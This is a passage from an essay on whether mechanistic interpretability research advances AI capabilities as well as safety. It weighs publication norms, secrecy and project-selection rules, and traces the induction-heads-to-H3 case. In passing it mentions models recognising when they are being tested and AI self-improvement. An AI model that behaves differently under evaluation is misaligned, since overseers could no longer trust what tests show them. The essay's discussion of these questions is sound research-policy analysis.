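Bushnaq agreed that interpretability had hardly improved capability by 2023, but he thought this was because researchers had learned almost nothing about what networks do inside. For the same reason, he argued, the field hadn't helped much with alignment either. By his standard for real success, researchers should be able to work out how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves, and then write an equivalent program by hand. They should also be able to hand-code a language model roughly as good as GPT-2, without any training.

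Anyone who could do that could probably build better models too. Bushnaq argued that developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so there was little reason to think these were close to the best that existing hardware and data allow. He was aiming for this level of understanding himself because he thought alignment required it.

He compared the theory of neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. He similarly expected a single technology tree to lead both to powerful AI and to control over its goals. Control is probably further up the tree, so whoever solves alignment will first have learned most of what it takes to build powerful AI. Some insights might help safety a little more than capability, but he doubted that anyone could tell which ones in advance, and often the field would know only years after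 publication.

Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it likely that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, there may be few known spillovers only because the field was not advanced enough to be useful to anyone.

One commenter in a related discussion thought that effective alignment research was capability research almost by definition, since being able to steer a powerful system is a powerful capability. This argument depends on a broad meaning of "capability". A model that reliably stops when told to is more useful, but it can't solve any new problems. The commenter also gave a more persuasive example, in which someone who wants to know whether a system keeps its values while improving itself might run small, enclosed experiments in self-improvement. Every technique that worked there would also work for someone who didn't care about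 the system's values.

Later statements from the field fit Bushnaq's picture. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he co-wrote, presents controlling models' behaviour and designing better networks as goals of the same understanding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses a similar image, a tree of scientific discovery, and expresses hope that it will lead from powerful but unreliable AI to intentionally designed systems. But these are hopes, and they don't show that each advance will help both goals equally.

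### What strict proportionality would mean for choosing projects

If Bushnaq's claim held exactly, every project's capability gain would be the same multiple k of its safety gain. A project's net value, ΔS − λΔC, would then be

ΔS(1 − λk).

If every project produces the same capability spillover, k, per unit of safety, a rule for selecting projects by their spillover doesn't help. Let λ be the harm from each unit of spillover, so that each unit of safety is worth 1 − λk after subtracting the harm. Suppose k is 0.2, an invented figure. When λ is 4, each unit of safety is worth 0.2, so researchers should choose the most useful project. When λ is 6, each unit is worth −0.2, so they shouldn't publish any of the work.

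Secrecy could still help, because it limits how much of the capability gain reaches people who will use it. Suppose a closed group gets half of the safety value from its findings and lets a tenth of the spillover escape. With λ at 6, each unit of safety then has a net value of 0.5 − 6 × 0.02, or 0.38. Someone who accepts proportionality and worries a great deal about spillover therefore has a reason to favour keeping research closed.

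### Soares's case for research closure

Nate Soares supported interpretability research but wanted parts of it to become private eventually. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought it was important for the field to grow, which secrecy would have hindered. But the field would have to succeed on a much larger scale to change how AI turns out, and he expected it to come across serious capability improvements first. It would therefore have to start working privately before it found them.

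He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely and promise not to use what they learned to push the capability frontier. He also thought it much more important to stop people from publishing research aimed directly at capability. He accepted that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brought powerful AI sooner, but he suspected it wouldn't.

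Even a participant who strongly favoured publishing gave some support to the idea of a turning point. When asked about an imaginary tool that explains every mechanism in a network in plain terms, the participant found the case for releasing it unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is that it speeds up interpretability research, and little of that research would be left to do.

Deciding when to close the research is much harder. If Bushnaq is right that the consequences of an insight often become clear only years later, a community that waits for proof of danger will close its research too late. Soares needs a less precise forecast, because he only has to judge how near the whole field is to useful results. One warning sign would be developers adopting interpretability methods, though the evidence for this in 2026 is mixed.

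A closed network would also take time to build. Bushnaq wanted confidentiality agreements and norms in place early, so that researchers wouldn't have to invent them when they had the least time. Someone replying to Soares suggested shared lists of trusted people, agreed security levels for messages and a forum off the public internet. They accepted that these measures would slow research down and offered no alternative that would slow it less.

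### Segerie on harm

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had similar concerns but concluded, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), that safety researchers were putting too much effort into interpretability and that the work might do more harm than good.

He expected capability researchers to benefit more easily than safety researchers from the same advance. Suppose interpretability shows that a network consists of separate modules. An engineer can try running only the modules a task needs and immediately measure the computation saved. A safety researcher using the same finding for oversight has no equally clear measure of success. His claim is stronger than proportionality, because it implies that even knowledge equally relevant to safety and capability will be used for capability first.

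Segerie's example was the logit lens, a technique that shows what a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. He pointed out that it had been used in practice to make models run faster and hadn't produced an oversight system for deception. If a model's prediction is already settled halfway through, the model can skip the remaining layers. But the paper he cited on faster inference used a very similar method without citing the logit lens. The paper shows that this kind of technique can improve capabilities, but not that the idea came from interpretability research.

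Segerie agreed with Bushnaq about what complete success would involve. He argued that rewriting GPT-4 as readable, modular code would itself take more than human intelligence, and that the result would be easy to optimise and might let an AI system improve itself. He also argued that by the time interpretability became really useful, it would be too hazardous to publish, and he thought the world was too poorly coordinated to handle that.

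Some of the harms on his list don't involve spillover. Interpretability can give researchers a false sense that they understand a model, and a company can point to its safety research to make its capability work look legitimate.

He proposed moving people to other work, such as technical research for AI governance, and steering development towards models that reason in readable English. He still thought some researchers should work on interpretability. In a later review, he said some of the post's claims had become incorrect, and that sparse autoencoders and representation engineering had made him more optimistic about progress. This weakens his case that the work has little safety value, but on the proportional view it also makes spillover more likely.

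The commenter who recommended safety-specific targets in the discussion of H3 had earlier observed, in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that interpretability had led to equally few lasting improvements in alignment and capability, but that papers using it for capability were far more numerous, and better, than those using it for alignment. However, a count of papers measures attempts, and capability researchers publish far more papers of every kind.

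### The rocket analogy

Another version of the objection concerns who funds the research. A later forum post compared interpretability to the American space programme. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and a rocket that can reach a chosen spot on the moon uses much the same technology as one that can reach a Soviet city. The post suggested that interpretability had also grown because it had a second use, which was helping AI companies find inefficiencies inside their models. Researchers might sincerely believe they were working on safety while commercial incentives steered them towards work that would also improve products. The post advised them to ask who would cite their work, because almost anyone can imagine a good use for it.

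Commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that rockets took up less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA spent a similar amount on spacecraft, which have little to do with missiles. NASA also usually adapted existing military rockets rather than designing new ones that the military later adopted. Others noted that satellites had military uses, and that the government wanted to show other countries that the American system was superior.

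In the main reply, which was about incentives, one commenter argued that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capability that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The commenter said that companies chose research largely based on what their leaders liked and which engineers were free, and that interpretability was popular because it offered well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most alignment research lacks. Another commenter thought the skills mattered more, since someone trained in interpretability can easily move to a well-paid machine learning job. The post's writer accepted that these explanations might account for most of the field's growth, but still thought interpretability had strong potential to improve capabilities.

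The commenters also argued about the influence of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. One thought his work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks, and so had probably improved many decisions about capability, much as a good algebra textbook might. Someone replied that a company has little reason to pay for benefits that spread so widely. That is a good answer to the claim about incentives, but it doesn't address the claim about spillover, because research can help every developer a little without being a good investment for any of them.

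Companies have another commercial reason to fund interpretability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that customers don't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Interpretability that solved this problem could bring in new customers without making the model more capable. The extra sales wouldn't be spillover in themselves, though they could pay for more powerful models. Companies' funding of interpretability is therefore poor evidence for or against the objection.

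### What an imperfect forecast can achieve

If usefulness and spillover are related but not exactly proportional, the value of a selection rule depends on what its forecasts track. The following small model illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a group forecasts the spillover of each proposed project and rejects the fraction q with the highest forecasts. Researchers whose projects are rejected switch to projects like those that passed. Let r be the correlation between the forecast and true spillover, and s the correlation between the forecast and safety value. s matters because people may call a project risky just for looking important.

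Assume that the forecast, the spillover and the safety value are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and they are linked only through their correlations. Let z be the cut-off above which the group rejects a project, and φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The rule then lowers the averages by these amounts, in standard deviations:

- Spillover falls by r·φ(z)/(1 − q).
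- Safety value falls by s·φ(z)/(1 − q).

If the group rejects the top fifth, q is 0.2, z is about 0.84 and φ(z) is about 0.28. Dividing 0.28 by 0.8 gives 0.35, so the average forecast falls by 0.35. Multiplying this by r gives the fall in spillover, and multiplying it by s gives the fall in safety value.

| r | s | Fall in spillover | Fall in safety value | λ above which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
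| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.21 | Never |

λ is the harm from one standard deviation of spillover divided by the good from one standard deviation of safety value. In the top row, the rule is worthwhile only if λ is greater than 2. When s is 0.1, it is worthwhile if λ is greater than one third.

The break-even value of λ is s/r, which doesn't depend on q. A stricter rule increases both falls in the same proportion, so it can't make up for a bad forecast, but asking a better question might. The answer to "Is this a fundamental discovery?" probably tracks safety value about as well as spillover, while the answer to "Would this remove a problem that is holding up training now?" may track spillover more closely.

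In this model, either of Bushnaq's two claims would be enough to undermine the selection rules. If safety value and spillover are perfectly correlated, any forecast must correlate equally with both, so s equals r and the break-even value is 1. The rule can then only replace important projects with minor ones. If nobody can predict spillover, r is zero, and a rule whose forecasts correlate positively with safety value does only harm.

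### When one project causes most of the spillover

Bell curves leave out the rare, very large effects that worried Hobbhahn and Chan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of 100 projects has a spillover of 100 and the other 99 have a spillover of 1 each, for a total of 199. A screen that has a 30% chance of rejecting the large one and rejects 20% of the rest would remove an average of 30 + 19.8 = 49.8 units, or 25% of the total. Rejecting a fifth of the projects at random would remove an average of 20%.

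The results also vary widely around the average. Seven times out of ten the screen misses the large project and removes only 10% of the spillover, while the other three times it removes 60%. A group that watched the screen in use for a few years would probably see it block many harmless projects and achieve very little, even if it was better than chance.

Recognising the rare project would help more than ranking the ordinary ones. Raising the chance of catching it from 30% to 60% would increase the average reduction in spillover from 25% to 40%. A more selective screen that kept the 30% chance but rejected only 5% of the ordinary projects would still remove 18% of the spillover, while stopping about a quarter as many projects.

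This argument assumes that the group can give up the large project. Hobbhahn and Chan expected safety benefits to be just as concentrated in a few findings. If the same finding accounts for most of the safety benefits and most of the spillover, a screen good enough to catch it would also stop the field's most valuable safety work. Under Soares's proposal, unlike a selection rule, a closed network could carry out the project and withhold the result.

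### Projects that depart from the line

If spillover were strictly proportional to safety value, projects with the same safety value would all have the same spillover. With only a strong correlation, their spillover could still differ considerably. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of spillover among projects with the same safety value would be 60% of that among all projects, and at 0.95 it would be 31%. Measured correlations between safety and capability benchmarks vary widely, although they describe models rather than research projects.

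Some interpretability work seems to be an exception to the claim that useful work always spills over into capabilities. In the 2023 debate, Stephen Casper noted that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, tend to make those networks perform worse. Anthropic's work on stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests is another example.

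Bushnaq could answer that these results are shallow and that he was talking about deep insights. The distinction is reasonable, but he would need a way to identify a deep insight before seeing how people use it. Otherwise he could call every safety result without spillover shallow, and no evidence could count against his claim. His comparison with physics is also incomplete. Quantum mechanics may be a single theory, but a radiation detector built on it brings nobody much closer to a bomb. Diagnostic tools could likewise have little spillover even if the theory behind them has more.

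Researchers could test the claim by taking a large set of interpretability findings that are several years old and counting how often later projects used each one for safety and for capability. If spillover is strictly proportional, the ratio of capability uses to safety uses should be roughly the same for every finding. Capability researchers outnumber safety researchers, which would raise the ratio for all the findings but wouldn't by itself make it differ between them. If the ratios did differ, judges who had seen only the original project plans could try to predict them. The selection rules can work only if the ratios vary and the judges predict them better than chance.

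Predicting capability spillovers may take knowledge that nobody has. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* gives the example of symbol grounding, which means tying a model's internal symbols to the things they stand for. Research on symbol grounding could help people specify human values, but it could also remove a limit on what models can do. If more computing power would remove that limit anyway, the research adds little to capability. To judge the project, a researcher would need to know what is holding models back.

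The field's weakness also makes the test difficult, because nearly useless findings are weak evidence about useful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how early success in mapping an artificially simple network of 512 neurons was followed by confusion in 2024 and 2025. Superposition would be a better test case, because people want to understand it for both safety and capability. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a method for separating a model's mixed features would be less likely to advance capability than a fundamental insight that decodes them throughout a transformer. If the method and the insight helped safety researchers equally but capability researchers very differently, strict proportionality would be false for one of the field's central problems.

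## The objection that avoiding spillover costs more than it saves

Someone can accept that selection rules reduce spillover and still reject them because they slow safety research. Several participants in the 2023 debate over publishing thought that spillover from interpretability was small compared with the safety progress that caution would prevent.

### The relative size of the two fields

One commenter argued that a published finding added proportionally far more to interpretability than to capability research, because far fewer people worked on interpretability in 2023 than on making models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpretability researchers produce 50 useful findings a year and capability researchers produce 5,000. If a new finding is as useful to each field as one of that field's own, it brings interpretability forward by about a week and capability by less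 than two hours.

On this view, anyone who wants to hold a finding back needs a strong reason to think that interpretability is unusually good for capability. The commenter saw no such reason in the record, and argued that improving how networks train is hard even for the many people who try, so people who aren't trying will rarely manage it. Another participant replied that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons either.

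The arithmetic works for a finding that each field uses once, but not for a tool. If a tool saves every user 1% of their working time, it speeds up both fields by 1%, however many people work in each. The argument from headcount is therefore stronger for publishing a single result than for releasing a general-purpose tool, unless the tool is much more useful to interpretability researchers.

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025. Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that year that the field was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. If he's right, a researcher who gives up an interpretability project because of its spillover may lose little by moving to a neglected area of safety.

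### Nanda's test question

In 2023 Nanda accepted that interpretability could help AI capabilities, and he gave induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him. He thought some indirect effects were too hard to trace, such as bringing people into the field or producing a basic insight that someone else builds on, and he expected that worrying about them would paralyse researchers. He also called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard, because he wanted a large field with many academics, some of whom would be excited about capabilities.

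Nanda's test is whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. It would flag a change that speeds up training and explains nothing, but not a finding that helps engineers and also explains how models work. The account of induction heads would pass because it taught people a lot about transformers, even though Nanda used it as an example of a direct effect on capability.

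So the question is a poor way to detect spillover. It is better for finding projects that offer safety researchers nothing. ΔS is close to zero for these projects, so any harm makes them bad.

This fits Nanda's main concern, which was the kind of research the field rewards. Like some others, he thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. The field was small and growing fast, which made its habits especially important. He wanted it to prize scientific understanding and the ability to steer systems, and said he would be sad if making models better became high-status. Some of the field has since moved toward rewarding such improvements, as Orgad and colleagues' proposal to count performance gains as successes shows.

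### How large the harm is

Richard Ngo thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He worried so little about spillover that he assumed most objectors were following a moral rule against contributing to capability rather than weighing consequences. He argued that even people who think in terms of such rules had bigger priorities, such as their community's relationship with AI companies. His guess about motives may be fair, but it doesn't show how large the spillover is.

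In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo objected to judging new science by the uses people can name beforehand. He argued that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought interpretability was the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning and that this was reason enough to pursue it, although he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

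Unforeseen uses can be harmful too, so Ngo's argument weakens confident forecasts of low spillover as much as those of high spillover. It favours basic research only if understanding networks helps safety more than capability. Ngo gave some support for this by arguing that people can make AI safe by design only by understanding what happens inside it. Developers have improved capability for years without that understanding, so the lack of it may hold back safety more than capability.

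Stephen Casper gave more specific evidence that more interpretable networks often perform worse. Besides bottlenecks, he listed adversarial training, compression, modular designs and disentanglement (training a network to represent different features separately) as techniques with this effect. He thought it might be especially important to publish this kind of work. He also named exceptions, including tools for editing models and some architectures.

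Casper's examples are mostly ways of changing a network so that people can interpret it. We can learn less from them about methods that analyse an ordinary network without changing it, as much of mechanistic interpretability does. Casper suspected that this work might not matter much to engineers for either safety or capability. He thought people should ask the same questions about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was already changing the world.

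Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had warned in 2023 that useful interpretability would be too hazardous to publish, later moved towards this view. Reviewing his own post, he marked that warning as generally wrong. He thought sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't improve capabilities much even if they became useful, and that researchers seemed to find it easier to delete capabilities with interpretability than to add them. But he wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if interpretability led to a completely new way of building models that needs much less data.

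### What caution costs

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a forum post from October 2023, makes the most detailed case for this objection. Its writer complained that people worried about AI risk had begun to treat slower progress as an end in itself. The post distinguishes three ways to slow AI down. Government enforcement applies to everyone, or at least to a large group. Voluntary coordination affects only organisations that worry about AI risk. The post criticises the third, individual withdrawal, which affects only the people who choose to hold back. Its examples include Convergence Analysis's advice to choose safer topics within interpretability.

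According to the post, this kind of withdrawal keeps safety research away from the people building the most powerful systems. It also makes the research worse, because researchers avoid certain subjects and talk to each other less freely. The writer and Bushnaq both thought that solving alignment involves learning how to build a general intelligence. Bushnaq concluded that researchers needed confidentiality agreements, while the writer concluded that researchers who avoid all implications for capability will avoid the work most likely to succeed. Which of them is right depends on how much harm the extra capability does.

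The post's main example of secrecy is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which decided in 2018 to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The post quotes someone who later judged that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The worry had been that the way two of the institute's leading figures thought would spread to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capability progress. The person thought there had been too little evidence for this and that the institute should have shared more. This is one person's judgement, which outsiders can't check without seeing the ideas.

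Caution can also discourage beginners. Nanda often met newcomers who had no mentor and were very stressed about causing harm. He thought they should concentrate on learning and finding out whether they enjoyed the work.

Established academics are a different case because they will publish something anyway. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne had colleagues who were producing stacks of papers that alignment researchers might call capability work. If the commenter persuaded some of them to try interpretability, they would choose projects that were interesting or likely to bring status, and would drift towards work with both safety and capability uses. The commenter still considered this an improvement on what they were doing. The argument is convincing for these colleagues, but it doesn't help a safety researcher choose between two interpretability projects.

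Another participant opposed seeking prestige from capability researchers because they would give most of it to work that helped them. This participant preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. Such workshops could preserve some of the benefits of publishing, but they are likely to miss people the organisers have never heard of.

Secrecy may be especially harmful to the development of tools. One commenter thought people underestimated this harm because they imagined that a single big insight would solve interpretability. If progress comes from a software package instead, the package needs thousands of users to report bugs, correct the documentation and add options. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, improved this way. The commenter expected good interpretability packages to increase capability too, and accepted that. They would rather have capability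 six months further ahead in five years, with everyone able to look inside their models, than prevent that increase and not have the tools.

The trade is attractive if the people who look inside their models make them safer. But the commenter imagined them looking inside to improve the models, which is also how spillover happens. Users mostly improve a tool for the jobs they want it to do. In a related exchange, another participant warned that someone could build a powerful system from well-understood components and still not understand the system.

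A reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* recommended weighing each case separately and described a type of idea that researchers can withhold with little loss. If an idea is true and anyone building artificial general intelligence will have to discover it, someone else will eventually publish it. A safety researcher can think about it privately until then and discuss work that depends on it afterwards. This is sensible if the safety work can wait, but the delay could do serious harm if that work needs many people and several years. The reply's writer used this approach and found it stressful, never knowing whether the decisions were right.

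The post's writer answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines. The writer thought fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits but believe equally uncertain harms. Researchers can also be biased the other way, since someone who enjoys a project has a reason to think it harmless.

### How much norms could slow capability

Six months is a tenth of five years, and a similar figure came up in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post. Participants were arguing about Gwern, a writer who didn't seem to be trying to advance capability but whom many deep learning researchers called an influence. A sceptic doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1% of the variation in capability. Someone replied that almost no individual does, but that publishing norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10%. That could change the chance of human extinction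 by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The sceptic agreed that norms could substantially affect capability, but thought they could also substantially affect interpretability, and that the trade-off was bad overall.

A ten per cent slowdown in capability progress seems too high an estimate for norms that cover only interpretability. Withholding papers can't slow progress by more than publishing them would have sped it up, so interpretability would have to account for about a tenth of all capability progress. The estimate is more plausible if the same norms spread to other machine learning research.

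The sceptic's point about effects on both fields can be made more precise. Suppose interpretability needs I more years at its present pace before it can prevent a disaster, and dangerous capability is C years away. A norm slows interpretability by a fraction y and capability by a fraction x. Interpretability is then ready in time if

I/(1 − y) < C/(1 − x).

The norm makes this condition easier to meet only if it slows capability by a larger percentage than it slows interpretability. Suppose that, without the norm, interpretability would be ready in 9 years and dangerous capability would arrive in 10. If the norm slows capability by 10% and interpretability by 5%, interpretability is ready after 9.5 years and dangerous capability arrives after 11.1, so the margin grows from 1 year to 1.6. If it slows capability by 1% and interpretability by 20%, interpretability is ready after 11.3 years,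 more than a year after dangerous capability arrives.

A secrecy norm that applies only to interpretability researchers will probably slow their own field more than it slows capabilities research. A rule for selecting projects is more likely to pass the test, because it moves researchers to other projects and lets them publish freely. The calculation also leaves out other safety work, such as preparing laws, which gains time from any delay in capabilities.

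The participants also disagreed about how much interpretability writing helps engineers. One expected leading machine learning researchers to include Chris Olah's publications in their top ten reading recommendations for becoming a better engineer. The sceptic expected them to recommend advice on debugging and software libraries, and put the odds at about four to one against any of Olah's interpretability pieces making the list, or a chance of about a fifth. The first participant would bet on it only if offered a two-to-one payout, which implies a chance of perhaps a third. This disagreement is fairly small, and a survey could settle it.

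### Whether past harmlessness reflects weak tools

Hobbhahn and Chan warned that interpretability may have done little for capability by 2023 only because its tools were weak. Nanda thought researchers should plan for success, because if they remained so bad at interpretability, they should give up and do something else. Anyone who works on interpretability for safety therefore has to expect better tools, so they can't rely on weak ones to keep spillover low. But while the tools are weak, withholding a result also does little harm to safety, so we can't learn much from the early record about the trade-off researchers would face with better tools.

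Another participant heard in conversation that demand for interpretability might also grow. As models get larger, trial and error costs more, so capability researchers may look to interpretability for ideas about what to try.

Interpretability has also improved models more often than the sceptics suggested. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases to defend the field against the charge that it has produced no major innovations. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method, a way of tracing a network's output back to parts of its input, and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. More recently, research on register tokens, extra inputs that a network can use for temporary storage, improved vision transformers. The list also includes H3. Someone worried about spillover could cite the same cases as evidence of harm.

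It is less clear how much these improvements mattered. One commenter knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The commenter also thought that attempts to build extra structure into networks rarely keep their advantage as models grow. Still, the commenter did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, because one lasting advance inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

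Interpretability tools were still uneven in 2026. Astral Codex Ten reported that using maps of a model's features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, had generally worked no better than simpler methods, but that the field was starting to feel exciting again. Weak tools could therefore still explain a lack of spillover.

### The value of delay in 2026

Commercial interpretability has made spillover a more practical question. In a discussion of Goodfire's plans, someone asked why the company didn't promise not to sell to the leading capability companies. A Goodfire researcher answered that it might want to sell them monitoring techniques, which seemed almost certainly benign. It might also find techniques that were good for alignment and produced a "small but bounded" gain in capability. The researcher said the final route to deployment was still unclear. The researcher seems to have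 treated spillover as a harm to weigh against benefits. But a company that would earn money from a technique is badly placed to judge alone whether the capability gain is bounded.

A safety researcher's caution achieves less if a company is about to develop the same method. But such companies also put published methods to commercial use sooner. They weaken the argument from headcount too, because people who use interpretability to improve products belong to both fields.

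Some researchers now argue that the speed of AI progress justifies more interpretability work. On The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath argued that this speed requires exploring every possible path, even though their own methods were too immature for frontier models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and hoped interpretability would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire adds that the steering wheel isn't properly connected and that the driver is looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

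If nobody can change the pace of AI progress, avoiding spillover has no benefit, and any norm that slows interpretability research only does harm. But this argument assumes that interpretability research doesn't itself speed up AI progress, and people who worry about spillover doubt that assumption.

AI systems that do research could change whether avoiding spillover is worthwhile. If they do much of the work, the number of people in each field matters less than the computing power that developers give to each. An AI system can also read every interpretability paper and test ideas that a busy engineer would overlook, which makes spillover from published work more likely. It might also rediscover a withheld result, so withholding the result would cause less delay. But each month of delay could be more valuable than in 2023 if developers use these systems to do a lot of safety research during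 it.

If the calls in September 2026 to slow the frontier lead to a binding agreement, it would probably delay capability far more than interpretability researchers could by withholding papers, so individuals would have less reason to hold back. But if the agreement limited computing power, developers would have a stronger incentive to get more out of the computing they were allowed. General insights into how networks learn could help them do that, which would make those insights riskier to publish. Inspectors would also need ways to check what a developer's models can do and whether they hide anything, so diagnostic tools would become more valuable.

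## Whether the rules would have caught past spillover

The best-documented case of capability spillover from interpretability began in March 2022, when Anthropic researchers published a study of induction heads. By the end of the year, a group based mainly at Stanford had drawn on it to design H3, an alternative to the transformer. Both groups explained their reasoning in detail, so we can work out what result each selection rule would have given at the start.

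### How an induction head works

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let each token collect information from earlier tokens. Induction takes two of them, in different layers. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word:

1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the one after it, so "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it.
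2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "cat" and searches for a token with a record of "cat". It finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" again.

Ordinary attention heads learn this mechanism during training without anyone designing it, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. A single layer of standard attention isn't enough, because "sat" and the second "cat" initially have no information in common. The mechanism works on any tokens, including random sequences.

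Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. People rely on this ability when they teach a model a task by putting examples in a prompt. The team analysed 34 transformers, most with one to six layers, though one series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

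In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period early in training when most in-context learning appeared. Deleting them from small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. The team didn't run this test on the largest models, so its evidence there was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that deleting induction heads from models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on an artificial prediction task to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model kept a little of its ability.

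### From the finding to H3

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size and updating it with each token. In 2022 they needed less computation than attention on long texts but were clearly worse at modeling language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two artificial tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to do such tasks explains most in-context learning in transformers. In the induction task, a model reads 30 tokens, including one special symbol, and must then recall what followed that symbol. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again.

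Existing state space models did badly, which suggested that they couldn't remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text. H3 adds both abilities. In simplified form, its output is

Q × store(shift(K) × V),

where Q, K and V are three different readings of the input. The shift holds on to the previous token, so multiplying it by V lets a value through only if the right key came just before it. The store keeps that value for the rest of the text. Multiplying by Q releases the value when the key appears again.

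The table shows accuracy on the two tasks and perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
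| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached 19.6, a point better than the transformer. But replacing H3 with Gated State Spaces in the hybrid still gave 19.8, although Gated State Spaces had done badly on both tasks. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore didn't depend on H3, the layer Fu and colleagues had designed with the help of the tasks.

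They trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. The paper's other main contribution, software that runs state space models faster on graphics cards, did not draw on interpretability research.

### Hyena and what came after it

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalised H3's design. It took recall and induction tasks from interpretability research, made them harder, and used them to identify which properties of attention a more efficient design had to reproduce. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its main component ran 100 times as fast as attention.

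*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the forum post comparing interpretability to the space programme, supports its case by quoting the team's statement that designs like Hyena, evaluated on interpretability benchmarks, might become the basis for efficient large models.

The tasks turned out to be too easy. For *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, including two of Hyena's designers, trained 17 models on the same data and compared the new designs with a strong transformer. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, Hyena 10.07 and H3 10.38. Across the new designs, 82% of the gap with the transformer came from places where a model had to repeat an association from earlier in the text, such as completing "Hakuna Matata means no" with "worries". A transformer with 70 million parameters did better at this than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

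H3 and Hyena had done well on the earlier tasks because those required only one recall, at a fixed position, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable positions, so Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version with several queries, called multi-query associative recall.

Architecture researchers still use that test. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) calls it a standard diagnostic benchmark, and *MDN* (2026) says it strongly predicts how well a design will model language. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) combines it with three other artificial tasks. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), a model has to remember up to 1,024 pairs in a sequence of 4,096 tokens, whereas the sequences in H3's recall task had 20 tokens.

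The designs have changed more than the tests. *Mamba* (2023) reports that architectures like H3 only partly solved a task that required copying scattered tokens and ignoring those in between. Mamba solved it by letting the input determine what the model stores. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba recalls by a mechanism that needs only one layer, rather than by induction. But it can't learn to recall without a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. H3's shift does much the same job, so part of H3's 2022 design may have lasted.

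These papers test research models, so they don't show how much this line of work has contributed to the models that companies sell.

### How much depended on the interpretability result

The citations make the interpretability result look more important than it probably was. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to 1969, and machine learning researchers had studied it by 2014. Perplexity scores also showed that state space models were behind. Arora and colleagues later found the cause by sorting the models' errors on ordinary text, which didn't require looking inside a model.

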